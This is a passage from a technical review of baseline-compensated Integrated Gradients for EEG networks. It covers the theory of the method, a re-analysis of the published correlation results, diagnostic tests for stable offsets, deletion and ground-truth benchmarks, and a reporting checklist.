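Someone who can run the network but not inspect it can get the same scores by replacing one channel at a time. Replacing channel $i$ of a recording with channel $i$ of a background recording lowers the output by $h_i(x_i) - h_i(y_i)$, and the score is the average of this difference over the background. The other channels don't affect the difference, so there is no need to replace channels in random orders. Both shortcuts fail if the network has a nonlinear layer between combining the channels and the output.

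### Averages over a group of recordings

Interactions make a single offset unreliable for individual recordings, but it can still give correct averages over a group, as long as the reference recordings are a random sample of that group.

Suppose a researcher wants the average Shapley value of channel $i$ over a group $G$ and has IG scores for every recording in it. The average of the corrected scores is the average IG score plus the average offset of the reference recordings. If these recordings are a random sample of $G$, their average offset is, in expectation, the average of $\phi_i - A_i$ over the whole group. The IG scores then cancel:

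$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{X \in G} A_i(X)}_{\text{average IG score}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{X \in G}\big[\phi_i(X) - A_i(X)\big]}_{\text{expected offset}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{X \in G}\phi_i(X)$$

The result holds for any network, however strongly its channels interact. Shapley sampling errors do not change it, because they average to 0.

In the interaction example, let the group consist of recordings A and B, with one of them drawn at random as the reference recording.

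| Estimate of the group average | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IG without correction | 8.025 | 18.025 |
| Corrected with A's offset | 4.725 | 0.325 |
| Corrected with B's offset | 2.375 | 2.675 |
| Average Shapley values | 3.55 | 1.5 |

Each corrected estimate is off by 1.175, but in opposite directions, so the errors average to zero over the two possible draws. In larger groups, using more reference recordings shrinks the error. If offsets have a standard deviation of 1.175, ten randomly drawn reference recordings give a standard error of about 0.37.

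A researcher could also skip IG and average the Shapley values of the reference recordings. In this example, that estimate would be wrong by about 5.2, more than four times the error with compensation. The IG scores help because they account for much of the difference between A and B, so the remaining error comes only from variation in the offset. If the offsets varied more than the Shapley values, compensation would make the estimate less precise.

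The random sample used to estimate the average offset must come from the group being averaged. In the interaction example, suppose patients have average powers of (6, 5) and controls have average powers of (4, 5). The average offset is then (−4.5, −16.5) for patients and (−5, −16) for controls. If a researcher estimates the offset from controls and applies it to patients, the average for channel 1 will be 0.5 too low and the average for channel 2 will be 0.5 too high, however many controls are sampled. This error carries over into the difference between the groups, which is usually what the researcher wants to know. Kawai and colleagues do not say which classes their ten reference recordings came from. This makes no difference for their temporal networks. For the networks that mix channels, ten recordings from both classes would give an unbiased average for a group with the same mixture,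 but not necessarily for either class alone.

The guarantee applies only to averages of signed scores. Hentschel points out that absolute values behave differently from signed scores when averaged over baselines, as they do here. If the researcher uses both A and B as reference recordings, the average offset for channel 1 is −4.475, and the corrected scores are 7.525 and −0.425. Their signed average is 3.55, the same as that of the Shapley values, 8.7 and −1.6. But the average absolute value is 3.975 for the corrected scores and 5.15 for the Shapley values.

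## What the EEG experiments found

Tachikawa et al. and Kawai et al. tested baseline compensation on three public datasets and two kinds of network. If the offset is constant only in additive models, compensated IG should match Shapley sampling almost perfectly in temporal networks, which keep the channels separate until the final layer, and only partly in spatiotemporal networks, which mix them earlier.

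### The datasets and the networks

| | Sleep stages (PhysioNet) | Seizures (CHB-MIT) | Alcoholism (UCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 healthy | 22 with epilepsy | 77 with alcoholism, 45 controls |
| Channels | 2 EEG, 1 eye movement | 22 EEG | 61 EEG |
| Sampling rate | 100 per second | 256 per second | 256 per second |
| Length of a recording | 30 seconds | Not stated | 1 second |
| Classes | 5 | 2 | 2 |
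| Test data | Same people, second day | Other people | Other people |

The alcoholism recordings come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *EEG Database* (1999). Each person wore 64 scalp electrodes and looked at pictures of objects in 120 trials. Kawai and colleagues left out three channels that were not EEG. They gave the networks unprocessed signals from all three datasets, so a zero input means no voltage.

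The test sets for seizures and alcoholism contain everyone whose subject number ends in 0 or 1. If the epilepsy patients are numbered 1 to 22, the seizure test set contains only five people.

The temporal network for sleep has six layers, with between 50 and 400 filters in each layer before the last. The temporal networks for the other two datasets are smaller, with 20, 40 and 10 filters and a final linear layer. Kawai and colleagues also trained spatiotemporal networks for these two datasets, but not for sleep. These networks filter each channel over time, combine electrodes, and then filter over time again.

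The published descriptions are not quite enough to rebuild the networks. Tachikawa and colleagues report five layers for the smaller temporal networks and Kawai and colleagues report four, although the results are the same. The spatial filters are described as spanning 64 electrodes, but the recordings have 61 or 22.

### The measure of agreement

Kawai and colleagues drew 200 recordings at random from each class and explained them with zero-baseline IG, compensated IG and Shapley sampling. IG used 200 steps, and Shapley sampling used 1,000 samples per channel. The offset came from ten other recordings, so no recording in the comparison contributed to its own correction.

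Nobody knows the true contributions of the electrodes, so both papers treat the Shapley sampling scores as the truth. They measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the channels:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of channels and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of channel $i$. The correlation is 1 if both methods put the channels in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

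| Network | Class | Compensated IG | Shapley sampling, repeated | IG, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Light sleep (N1) | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.180 |
| Temporal | Light sleep (N2) | 0.970 | 0.953 | 0.655 |
| Temporal | Deep sleep (N3) | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.925 |
| Temporal | REM sleep | 0.963 | 0.970 | 0.665 |
| Temporal | Awake | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.326 |
| Temporal | Seizure | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.817 |
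| Temporal | No seizure | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.293 |
| Temporal | Alcoholism | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.260 |
| Temporal | Control | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.258 |
| Spatiotemporal | Seizure | 0.806 | 0.983 | 0.695 |
| Spatiotemporal | No seizure | 0.917 | 0.982 | −0.037 |
| Spatiotemporal | Alcoholism | 0.793 | 0.989 | 0.323 |
| Spatiotemporal | Control | 0.739 | 0.988 | 0.331 |

Both papers label the fourth column "SS", for Shapley sampling. A set of scores has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the values in this column must come from a second run with new random samples. They indicate how much sampling noise alone lowers the correlation.

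### Temporal networks

In the temporal networks, compensated IG scores between 0.963 and 0.996, while IG with a zero baseline scores between 0.180 and 0.925. Compensated IG also scores higher than the repeated run of Shapley sampling in seven of the nine rows and ties with it in one.

One would expect this in an additive network, even though Shapley sampling is the standard of comparison. The only sampling error in compensated IG comes from the offset, and averaging over ten recordings reduces it to less than a third of the error in a single Shapley estimate. Compensated IG should therefore come closer to the exact Shapley values than a second run of Shapley sampling does.

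A rank correlation of $\rho$ between two orderings of $n$ electrodes corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference in rank of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)/6}$. For alcoholism, with 61 electrodes, the correlation of 0.994 means that an electrode typically moves by about two places. With the zero baseline it moves by about 21 places, which is little better than the 25 places expected from a random order.

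The zero baseline did best for deep sleep and seizures, and much worse for light sleep (N1) and recordings without a seizure. Neither paper comments on this difference. It is probably because deep sleep and seizures produce large waves, so the channels' IG scores are far apart and a constant error in each one rarely changes their order. In a quiet recording the scores are closer together, so the same error can change the order. A user who checked the zero baseline only on recordings with obvious seizures could conclude that it works well.

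### Spatiotemporal networks

In the spatiotemporal networks, the scores range from 0.739 to 0.917 for compensated IG and from −0.037 to 0.695 for IG with a zero baseline. Repeated Shapley sampling also reaches at least 0.982 in these networks, so sampling noise explains very little of compensated IG's shortfall. The rest is consistent with the expectation that mixing channels makes the offset vary between recordings.

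The correction helps more for recordings without a seizure. Their typical error falls from about nine places out of 22, which is no better than a random order, to between two and three. For recordings with a seizure, it falls from about five places to four. This may be because most of the ten reference recordings contained no seizure, though their classes are unknown.

For alcoholism and controls, the correction reduces the typical error in an electrode's rank, relative to the Shapley ranking, from 20 places out of 61 to between 11 and 13. This is a clear improvement, but an electrode near the top of the corrected ranking may not be near the top of the Shapley ranking.

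### Correlations for single recordings

Neither paper says whether the correlations are for individual recordings or for attributions averaged over all 200. This matters because a single offset matches group averages more easily than it matches individual recordings.

The sleep results show that the reported correlations combine many recordings, most likely as the mean of a separate correlation for each. With three channels and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Comparing two averaged attributions would therefore give one of these values, not a value such as 0.983.

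The last digits of the values support this. The mean of 200 such correlations is always a multiple of 0.0025, so after rounding to three decimals it ends in 0, 3, 5 or 8. All twelve values for N1, N2, N3 and REM sleep follow this pattern. If the last digits were random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 60,000. The values for wakefulness do not fit the pattern, perhaps because the number of recordings was different.

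This gives a rough count of the wrong rankings, because each one lowers the sum of the correlations by at least 0.5 and at most 2. For N1, compensated IG ordered the three channels differently from Shapley sampling in at most 7 of the 200 recordings, while the zero baseline did so in at least 82. For N3, or deep sleep, the zero baseline was wrong in at most 30, so it was already adequate for most recordings.

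With 22 or 61 channels, a correlation can take far more values, so the digits are not enough to determine how the other rows were calculated. The same procedure was probably used for the whole table. If so, the results for temporal networks are good evidence that compensated IG reproduces Shapley rankings for single recordings, not just on average.

The papers report means without any measure of spread, so there could still be large differences between recordings. A mean of 0.8 could come from 200 recordings at 0.8, or from 160 with perfect agreement and 40 with none. A measure of spread would be useful because the quality of explanations can vary between individual samples even for methods that do well overall. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* (2023) found this when it compared seven attribution methods on three EEG datasets. IG was among the four methods that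 did better than randomly generated maps.

The sleep data are also a weak test because they have only three channels, so a random order is right one time in six. A reviewer of the 2022 paper objected that a dataset with two EEG electrodes has no spatial information about brain activity. Kawai and colleagues agreed that it has very little, but replied that their method also suits the simple EEG devices with few channels that are now available.

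### What agreement with Shapley sampling can prove

Baseline compensation corrects IG scores using Shapley sampling, and the experiments also judge the corrected scores against Shapley scores. A high correlation therefore means that compensated IG reproduces the Shapley scores with less computation, which is useful. The two papers claim this and also that the corrected scores are more reliable explanations than the original ones, but the second claim follows only if one already accepts the Shapley scores as correct.

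The comparison cannot detect errors that both methods share. Unrepresentative background data, for example, would distort both sets of scores in the same way, and the correlation would stay high.

In temporal networks the agreement also follows from algebra, because the offset is constant in any additive model. The high correlations there confirm that the software works and that 1,000 samples are enough to rank the channels. The spatiotemporal networks are a real test of the agreement, since the theory doesn't predict how close it should be.

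A rank correlation also ignores signs and sizes. The scores (5, 3, 1) and (1, −1, −3) have a correlation of 1, although every channel is evidence for the class in the first set and two of the three are evidence against it in the second. Baseline compensation often changes signs, so a rank correlation leaves out one of its main effects. An ordinary correlation would have the same problem, because it does not change when the same number is added to every score. The average absolute difference between the scores would be more informative.

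Other EEG researchers also treat agreement between methods as a sign of reliability. *E-MDD* (2026), a study of depression, used IG, DeepSHAP and occlusion to rank 512 values inside a network. Occlusion measures how the output changes when part of the input is hidden. The rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.948 to 0.985. This is somewhat stronger evidence than agreement between a corrected method and the source of its correction, because the three methods work in different ways, though they could still share a mistake.

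Checking attribution maps independently requires data in which the correct answer is known. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated EEG containing a signal at known times, frequencies and scalp positions. They trained networks to detect the signal and compared the maps from twelve attribution methods with the true pattern. They then randomised the training labels or the network's weights to see whether the maps changed, as maps should if they depend on what the network has learned.

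A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. ScoreCAM's scalp maps were among the closest to the true pattern, but they changed little when the labels were random. DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside a network with its activity for a reference input, did well on both. The study included neither IG nor compensated IG, so it doesn't show whether baseline compensation works, but a study with the same design that included both would.

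### The scalp maps for alcoholism

Both papers illustrate the method with maps of the head in which red areas contribute positively to a class and blue areas negatively. Each map averages many recordings. Tachikawa and colleagues used 200. Kawai and colleagues report 200 in their methods but 100 in their captions.

For the temporal network, Kawai and colleagues describe the compensated maps as "indistinguishable" from those of Shapley sampling, while the zero baseline gave a different distribution. One reviewer disagreed, seeing clear differences in the maps for both networks, for example in the midfrontal area, and asked what "indistinguishable" meant and how it had been measured.

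Kawai and colleagues responded that the correlations are above 0.99 for the temporal network, and described its maps as almost identical. For the spatiotemporal network, they gave a correlation of about 0.7 and called the maps "slightly different". They kept the word "indistinguishable" for the temporal maps and added the correlations to the text.

The answer does not fully meet the objection. The maps show averages, whereas the correlations almost certainly describe single recordings. The correlations also compare the order of the electrodes rather than the strength of the colours, so a correlation above 0.99 is compatible with a visible difference in one area. Sampling error in the offset, which averaging over recordings does not remove, could produce such a difference. For the spatiotemporal maps, "slightly" understates the difference, since electrodes typically differ by 11 to 13 places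 in single recordings.

Kawai and colleagues also compared the maps for the two classes. With compensation or Shapley sampling, many areas that were positive for alcoholism were negative for controls. The two maps looked alike with the zero baseline, which they present as a sign that it risks producing false explanations.

This pattern can arise from simple arithmetic if both maps explain the same logit for two groups of people. Suppose one channel's term in that logit averages 12 for people with alcoholism, 10 for controls and 0 for a flat line. If the background data contain equal numbers of both groups, the background average is 11. The average Shapley scores are then +1 for people with alcoholism and −1 for controls, while IG with a zero baseline gives +12 and +10.

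The opposite signs therefore come from comparing each group with a mixture of the two, so they are not separate evidence that the scores are correct. But the example does show what is wrong with the zero baseline for this purpose, because the groups differ by 2 and both zero-baseline maps mostly reflect the 10 they share.

The same reviewer asked whether the maps agree with neuroscience. The compensated maps emphasise the visual area at the back of the head and the frontal area. Kawai and colleagues replied that people with alcoholism have weaker positive responses to visual stimuli, and that an earlier analysis of the same dataset had found differences between the groups in these two regions. They add in the paper that judging whether the maps are plausible would require further analyses of frequencies and of the coherence between electrodes.

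The match is encouraging but weak evidence. The participants were looking at pictures, so many patterns of visual or frontal activity would have seemed plausible. The match is also about where the groups differ, and a network can classify people without using all of those differences.

### The accuracy cost of keeping channels separate

| Dataset | Temporal network | Spatiotemporal network |
|---|---|---|
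| Sleep stages | 81.6% | Not tested |
| Seizures | 83.4% | 88.7% |
| Alcoholism | 69.5% | 77.1% |

The temporal network is less accurate than the spatiotemporal networks, by 5.3 percentage points for seizures and 7.6 for alcoholism. It makes almost 50% more mistakes for seizures and a third more for alcoholism. Mixing channels may not account for the whole difference, since the spatiotemporal networks also use longer time filters.

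For alcoholism, the temporal network's accuracy of 69.5% is only a little above what a network could achieve without using the EEG. Of the 122 people, 77 have alcoholism, so if every person contributed equally, always answering "alcoholism" would be right 63.1% of the time. The temporal network is 6.4 points better than that, and the spatiotemporal network is 14 points better.

The exact accuracy of guessing is uncertain because the papers do not give the proportion of each class in the test set. People also contribute unequal numbers of recordings. Ingber (1997), in *EEG Data*, reports 11,075 files in the full dataset, about three quarters of the 14,640 expected from 122 people with 120 trials each.

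Akinci, Celik and Ertugrul (2026), in *Impact of Validation Strategy on Machine Learning Performance in EEG-Based Alcoholism Classification*, avoided this uncertainty by using 150 recordings from each group, so that guessing is right half the time. Their best classifier used statistics and frequency measures from 20 electrodes and was 78.3% accurate on people who were not in its training data. The comparison is loose because they excluded recordings with artefacts and Kawai and colleagues did not, but it suggests that the recordings contain a good deal of information that the temporal network missed.

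The temporal maps for alcoholism may correctly describe how that network classifies EEG data, but it misclassifies about three in ten test examples, so the maps are a poor guide to how alcoholism affects the brain. The spatiotemporal network is a better classifier, but its corrected scores are less accurate.

Kawai and colleagues conclude that users should choose a network based on whether they value reliable explanations or accuracy more. Baseline compensation does not make this choice much easier, because it works best in the less accurate networks, where users can already read the exact channel scores from the final layer.

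### Replications and later uses

All 39 correlations and all five accuracies in the 2022 article match those in the 2018 preprint to the last digit, so the two publications count as one set of experiments. The later article adds the maps for the control group and the spatiotemporal network, details of the networks, and a longer discussion. Neither paper reports results for several networks trained from different random starting points, so it is unknown how much the correlations would vary.

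Searches of the web, preprint servers and PubMed found no independent replication of the experiments and no later use of the method, although a citation index might list some. In 2018, Tachikawa and colleagues planned to apply the method to electrocardiograms and to acceleration data from human movement, and in 2022 Kawai and colleagues named the same two applications as future work.

EEG researchers have continued to use IG without compensation, as in *Uncovering EEG Patterns Consistently Associated with Cybersickness Discomfort* and the depression study by Šarčević and Frid. Sandhu and colleagues also used IG without compensation, but a correction for each channel would not have helped them because their network had only one channel.

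An offset could affect the results of *Enhanced Neural Responses to Self-Name Stimuli* (2026). The study trained a network to recognise the brain's response to unexpected sounds, including the listener's own name. It computed IG with an all-zero baseline, averaged the scores over trials and people, and tested whether each electrode's contribution differed from the average over the scalp. If the zero baseline raises one electrode's score by a similar amount in everyone, averaging does not remove the error, and the test can mark that electrode as significant.

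## Testing the correction on a new model

Before applying baseline compensation to a new network, a user needs to know whether one offset fits all the recordings. The user may be able to tell from the architecture. If not, they can compare the offsets of several recordings and check whether the average offset predicts the Shapley values of other recordings.

### Finding where the channels meet

The user goes through the layers from the input to find the first one that combines channels. If everything from that layer to the output is linear, the network is additive, and the user can read exact channel scores from it without compensation.

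In PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, an ordinary one-dimensional convolution over time takes the electrodes as input channels and mixes all of them in the first layer. The code can be misleading because the filters slide only along the time axis. A two-dimensional convolution whose filters are one electrode high keeps the electrodes separate.

A numerical check guards against such mistakes. It uses a recording $X$ and a background recording $Y$, and measures how much the output changes when channel $i$ of $Y$ is replaced with channel $i$ of $X$. It then measures the effect of the same replacement when all the other channels come from $X$. In an additive network, the two changes are equal up to rounding. In the earlier example with an interaction, they were 9 and 8.4 for channel 1. The check takes $2n + 2$ runs for $n$ channels, or 46 runs for 22 channels. It is worth repeating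 with several pairs of recordings, because an interaction can be small for one pair by chance.

*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) uses a similar comparison to express the strength of interactions as a percentage. The model had 14 factors, such as carbon dioxide and methane, and its output was the accumulated warming above 2°C. Changing one factor at a time produced effects totaling 108.85 degree-years, while changing all of them together produced 141.30. The difference is 23% of the combined effect. For an EEG network this percentage is only a rough guide, since interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

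### Comparing the offsets of several recordings

If the channels interact, the next step is to estimate the offset separately on several recordings from each class. Sampling error alone makes these estimates differ a little.

Suppose a seizure detector mixes channels, and the user estimates offsets on eight recordings with 1,000 Shapley samples per channel. If the sampled differences have a standard deviation of 3.2, each offset has a standard error of $3.2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.10. The table gives invented offsets for two electrodes, O1 at the back of the head and T7 over the left temple.

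| Electrode | Recordings without a seizure | Recordings with a seizure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | −4.05, −3.92, −4.11, −3.96 | −4.02, −3.88, −4.09, −3.97 | −4.00 | 0.08 |
| T7 | −2.1, −1.9, −2.3, −1.7 | −3.4, −4.2, −3.0, −3.8 | −2.80 | 0.94 |

O1's offsets differ by no more than sampling error would explain. T7's standard deviation is more than nine times the standard error, so its offset depends on the recording. To turn this into a test, divide each offset's distance from the mean by the standard error, square the results and add them up:

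$$Q_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{D_i(R_k) - D_i}{\mathrm{SE}_i}\right)^2$$

Here $D_i(R_k)$ is the offset from recording $R_k$ alone and $D_i$ is the mean. If the true offset is constant, $Q_i$ is about $K - 1$, which is 7 here, and exceeds 14.1 one time in twenty. $Q_i$ is 4.6 for O1 and 612 for T7. With 22 channels, about one would exceed 14.1 by chance, so a higher limit, about 22, is more suitable.

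A high $Q_i$ does not always matter in practice, because with enough samples the test detects even tiny variations. T7's standard deviation of 0.94 is harmless if the channels' scores are 20 apart, but not if they are 1 apart.

The comparison requires independent random draws for each recording. A more sensitive version uses the same random orders and background recordings for every recording. In an additive network, every offset then contains the same sampling error, so the offsets differ only by the error in approximating IG's integral. Any larger difference comes from an interaction.

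Pairing each order with its reverse can make Shapley estimates more precise, but Jansma shows that it reduces the variance only if the two differences in a pair are negatively correlated. In an additive network, an order and its reverse give the same difference if they use the same background recording, so half of the runs are wasted. The standard error must be calculated from the pair averages, because the two differences in a pair are not independent.

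### Predicting held-out recordings

Offsets are hard to interpret on their own, so the user should also look at the errors they cause in the final scores. This takes a second set of recordings, preferably from other people. For each recording, the user computes Shapley values, adds the mean offset to the IG scores and compares the corrected scores with the Shapley values. The next table continues the example with two held-out recordings.

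| Recording | Electrode | IG | Corrected score | Shapley value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | O1 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Seizure | T7 | 3.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| No seizure | O1 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| No seizure | T7 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |

Sampling alone would cause errors of about 0.11, which explains the errors for O1 but not those for T7. In the seizure recording, T7 has the wrong sign, but the two electrodes are ranked correctly, so a rank correlation would miss the mistake. In the other recording, the ranking is wrong, which a count of correct signs would miss because both signs are correct.

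T7's errors also average to zero over the two recordings. The user should therefore report each channel's mean absolute error as well as its mean error, both separately for each class. When comparing signs, it makes sense to count only Shapley values at least two standard errors from zero. When comparing ranks, a second run of Shapley sampling shows how much agreement is possible, as in the experiments of Kawai and colleagues.

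The corrected scores should also predict the held-out Shapley values better than either the uncorrected IG scores or the average Shapley values of the reference recordings. If those averages predict equally well, the IG scores add no information about the individual recording.

With 22 channels, 1,000 random orders take about 23,000 runs per recording. Eight reference recordings and ten held-out ones therefore take about 414,000 runs.

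### Why the completeness check cannot detect a bad offset

As in the earlier interaction example, individual offsets can differ between recordings, but their total across all channels stays the same. When T7's offset falls from −2.0 to −3.6, the other channels' offsets must rise by a total of 1.6. So if only one channel clearly fails the stability test, the likely explanation is either a calculation error or small offsetting changes spread over many other channels.

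Completeness does not reveal sampling error either. Jansma proves that estimated Shapley values have the correct sum at every sample size if all features share the same random orders. In the first two-channel example, recording A got scores of 8 and −6 from a single order. These add up to 2, the difference between the model's outputs for A and for the background recording drawn, but the true Shapley values are 6 and −3.

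Sarpong and Commey call the completeness check trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by design. The check can still reveal software mistakes, such as using a logit in one calculation and a probability in the other.

### How the failures differ

**Too few samples.** The offsets are scattered, but only as much as their standard errors predict, and more samples reduce the scatter. On held-out recordings, part of a channel's error is the same every time. Jansma gives a number of orders that keeps the errors of all $n$ channels below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$:

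$$M \ge \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

Here $r$ is the largest range of the single differences for any channel. For $r = 20$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound requires 5,424 orders for 22 channels and 6,240 for 61. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) also applies to sampled channel scores. The bound is conservative, since 5,424 orders give a standard error of only 0.04 when the standard deviation is 3.2. The range is also rarely known in advance.

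If the reference recordings all come from one class, their offsets may agree fairly well, but the errors on the other class will mostly have the same sign. If the user had estimated T7's offset only on recordings without a seizure, it would have been −2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.26, and the scores for seizures would be about 1.6 too high. Using a separate offset for each class would help, but T7's offsets also vary within each class, and the scores would jump when a small change in the signal changed the predicted class.

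**Interactions.** The offsets vary by more than their standard errors, and taking more samples does not reduce the excess variation. Plotting a channel's offset against its power relative to the other channels may show the pattern.

Both tests can succeed even if the background data are unsuitable, because the reference and held-out attributions use the same background. The average score of each channel over the recordings to be explained is a better indication. In an additive network, this average is 0 if the recordings resemble the background data. Suppose the amplifier in a second hospital records amplitudes 20% higher, which makes the powers 44% higher. In the additive two-channel example, the average scores there would be 1.76 and 6.6 because of the amplifier, not the patients. If a new background sample from the second hospital changes the offset by much more than its standard error,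 the user has to decide which hospital's background data to compare the recordings with.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a sequence of checks for disagreements between methods, which is worth following before attributing a mismatch to any of these causes. The first check is whether both methods explain the same output and use the same features. The second compares their reference data, and the third measures the approximation error of each method against a run with a larger budget.

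### Deletion tests

All the tests so far take the Shapley values as correct. Deletion tests instead remove the highest-scoring features and measure how much the output falls. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining large pretrained EEG networks, replaces deleted channels with their mean and deleted time points with random noise of the same mean and variance. It then compares the fall in the network's confidence with the fall after random deletions.

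The replacement value in a deletion test is itself a baseline, and it can determine which method the test favours. Recording C in the additive example had powers of 8 and 5, IG scores of (8, 15) and corrected scores of (4, 0). Replacing channel 1 with a flat line lowers the output by 8, and replacing channel 2 lowers it by 15, so the test favours uncorrected IG. If the replacements come from the background recordings, the average falls are 4 and 0, and the test favours the corrected scores. In an additive model, each method's scores exactly match the falls in output when the replacements come from that method's own reference. A deletion test therefore cannot show whether the correction was an improvement unless the user has already decided what should count as a missing channel.

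Replacement values can also resemble one of the classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five attribution methods on four datasets, with six common replacement rules and a range of constants. They deleted time points in order of score, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and compared the network's confidence. In the dataset they analyzed in detail, the order made almost no difference for one class under any of the common rules, but a large difference for many recordings of the other. If a network associates zeros with "no seizure", replacing evidence in a seizure-free recording with zeros may only make the network more confident. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results by class and using several replacements.

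Retraining the network after each deletion avoids testing it on unfamiliar inputs. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and the retrained network is no longer the one the user wanted to explain.

### Tests with known answers

A user can avoid choosing a replacement value by testing on data with a known answer. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal did this with simulated EEG at five noise levels. A signal from one source in the brain reaches all the electrodes, so they compared the scores across the whole scalp with the true pattern instead of looking for one correct electrode.

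Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared the results of deletion tests with the known locations of the features that distinguish two classes. They hid a shape, such as a pulse or a sine wave, in series of 150 noisy time points. The two classes differed only in the shape's height or length. Judged by the known locations, the attributions were better for the class with the larger shape in seven of eight datasets, but the deletion test favored the other class in six of eight. For individual series, the average correlations between the two measures were between −0.18 and 0.291.

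Even if we know where the signal is, we may not know what the network uses. A network can recognise a raised stretch of signal by its edges alone, and an attribution that highlights only the edges would then be correct.

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty with networks whose weights were set by hand. The benchmark has 14 networks that each detect a particular group of atoms in a molecule. All of them classified millions of test molecules without an error. An explanation counts as perfect if every atom in the group scores higher than every atom outside it.

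The results are a reason not to treat Shapley sampling as the truth. For the largest group, Shapley sampling was perfect for only 3 of 22 molecules, while IG was perfect for all 22. Matuszek and colleagues used 100 samples and found that more samples helped. But for another group, IG was imperfect for 173 of 1,137 molecules, about 15%. In one of these, IG gave credit to an irrelevant carbon atom because the atom briefly affected the output near the end of the path, when all the features were at about 98% of their full values.

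Another network, of a more conventional design, encoded an oxygen atom as a vector of zeros. Masking the atom with zeros therefore changed nothing, so neither IG nor Shapley sampling gave it credit, although the network needed it. In such a case the offset would be stable and the held-out errors small, because both methods make the same mistake.

The researchers also built two networks that gave identical predictions for real molecules but very different IG maps. This is consistent with implementation invariance, because the networks gave different predictions for the partly scaled molecules along IG's path.

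Matuszek and colleagues advise against using WOMBAT to rank methods. It can prove that a failure is possible and help explain it, but it cannot show how common the failure is in trained networks. WOMBAT also tests only the order of the scores, and it did not include compensated IG.

The same idea is easy to apply to EEG. One can replace the trained network with a formula such as $p_1 + 3p_2 + c\,p_1p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the powers of two channels in real recordings, and calculate the exact Shapley values. With $c = 0$, the corrected scores should match these values to within sampling error. Increasing $c$ then shows how strong an interaction must be before the stability test detects it.

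### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They offer it as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. The table shows the checklist applied to compensated IG.

| Item | Subject | What to report for compensated IG |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and output | The architecture, where the channels meet, and the logit explained |
| R2 | Features and display | Signed sums for each channel, and any averaging or rescaling of the maps |
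| R3 | Reference | The IG baseline, and the source and number of background recordings |
| R4 | Absent features | Replacement of whole channels with channels from background recordings |
| R5 | Path and sampling | The number of IG steps, and whether random orders are paired |
| R6 | Axioms | The total to which the scores add up, and the properties that may fail |
| R7 | Approximation | Samples, random seeds, and the standard error of each channel's offset |
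| R8 | Randomisation checks | Whether the scores change when the weights or training labels are random |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Held-out errors in size, sign and rank for each class, and a measure of stability |
| R10 | Known failures | Unstable channels, and recordings unlike the background data |

For R7, the checklist gives an example in which IG with 200 steps differs from a run with 2,000 by less than 1%. For R8, the user must estimate a new offset after randomising the network, because with the old offset, part of the original map would remain whatever the new weights were. Sandhu and colleagues left model randomisation to future work in their sleep study.

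The stability measure in R9 usually describes how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Adding a constant to each channel does not affect these changes, so the result is the same with and without compensation.

Studies should also publish the mean offset of each channel, its spread, and the number and classes of the reference recordings. Readers can then subtract the offsets to recover the original IG scores and see which conclusions depend on the correction.

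## Choosing another reference when compensation does not fit

Baseline compensation keeps a poor baseline and corrects the scores afterwards. It fails when the offsets differ between recordings, and it cannot correct the scores of single time points, because each channel has only one offset. The alternative is to use a better reference for IG from the start. Researchers have proposed single inputs, averages over many inputs and even changes to the network, and what the scores measure depends on which of these is used.

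### The mean input

The simplest replacement for zero is the average of the training data. The attributions then explain why the output differs from the output at the average input, and they take no more computation than with a zero baseline. This works perfectly in a linear model, but in other models the average may be a state that never occurs.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a much-studied set of three equations derived from a simplified model of a heated fluid:

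$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The state moves around one wing of a butterfly-shaped figure, crosses to the other wing at irregular times, and never repeats. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead and used the mean state as the baseline for IG.

The equations stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so over a long run both average 0. But if $x$ and $y$ are ever exactly 0, they stay at 0, and $z$ decays toward 0, halving about every 0.25 time units. A trajectory that keeps crossing between the wings can therefore never pass through the mean state, so IG compares every forecast with one made from a state the trajectory never reaches.

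The harm is probably small here, because trajectories come close to $x = y = 0$ between the wings. But in an EEG window with thousands of values, the mean is far from every recording. Higgs and colleagues add that even a path between two real states can cross regions with no physical meaning.

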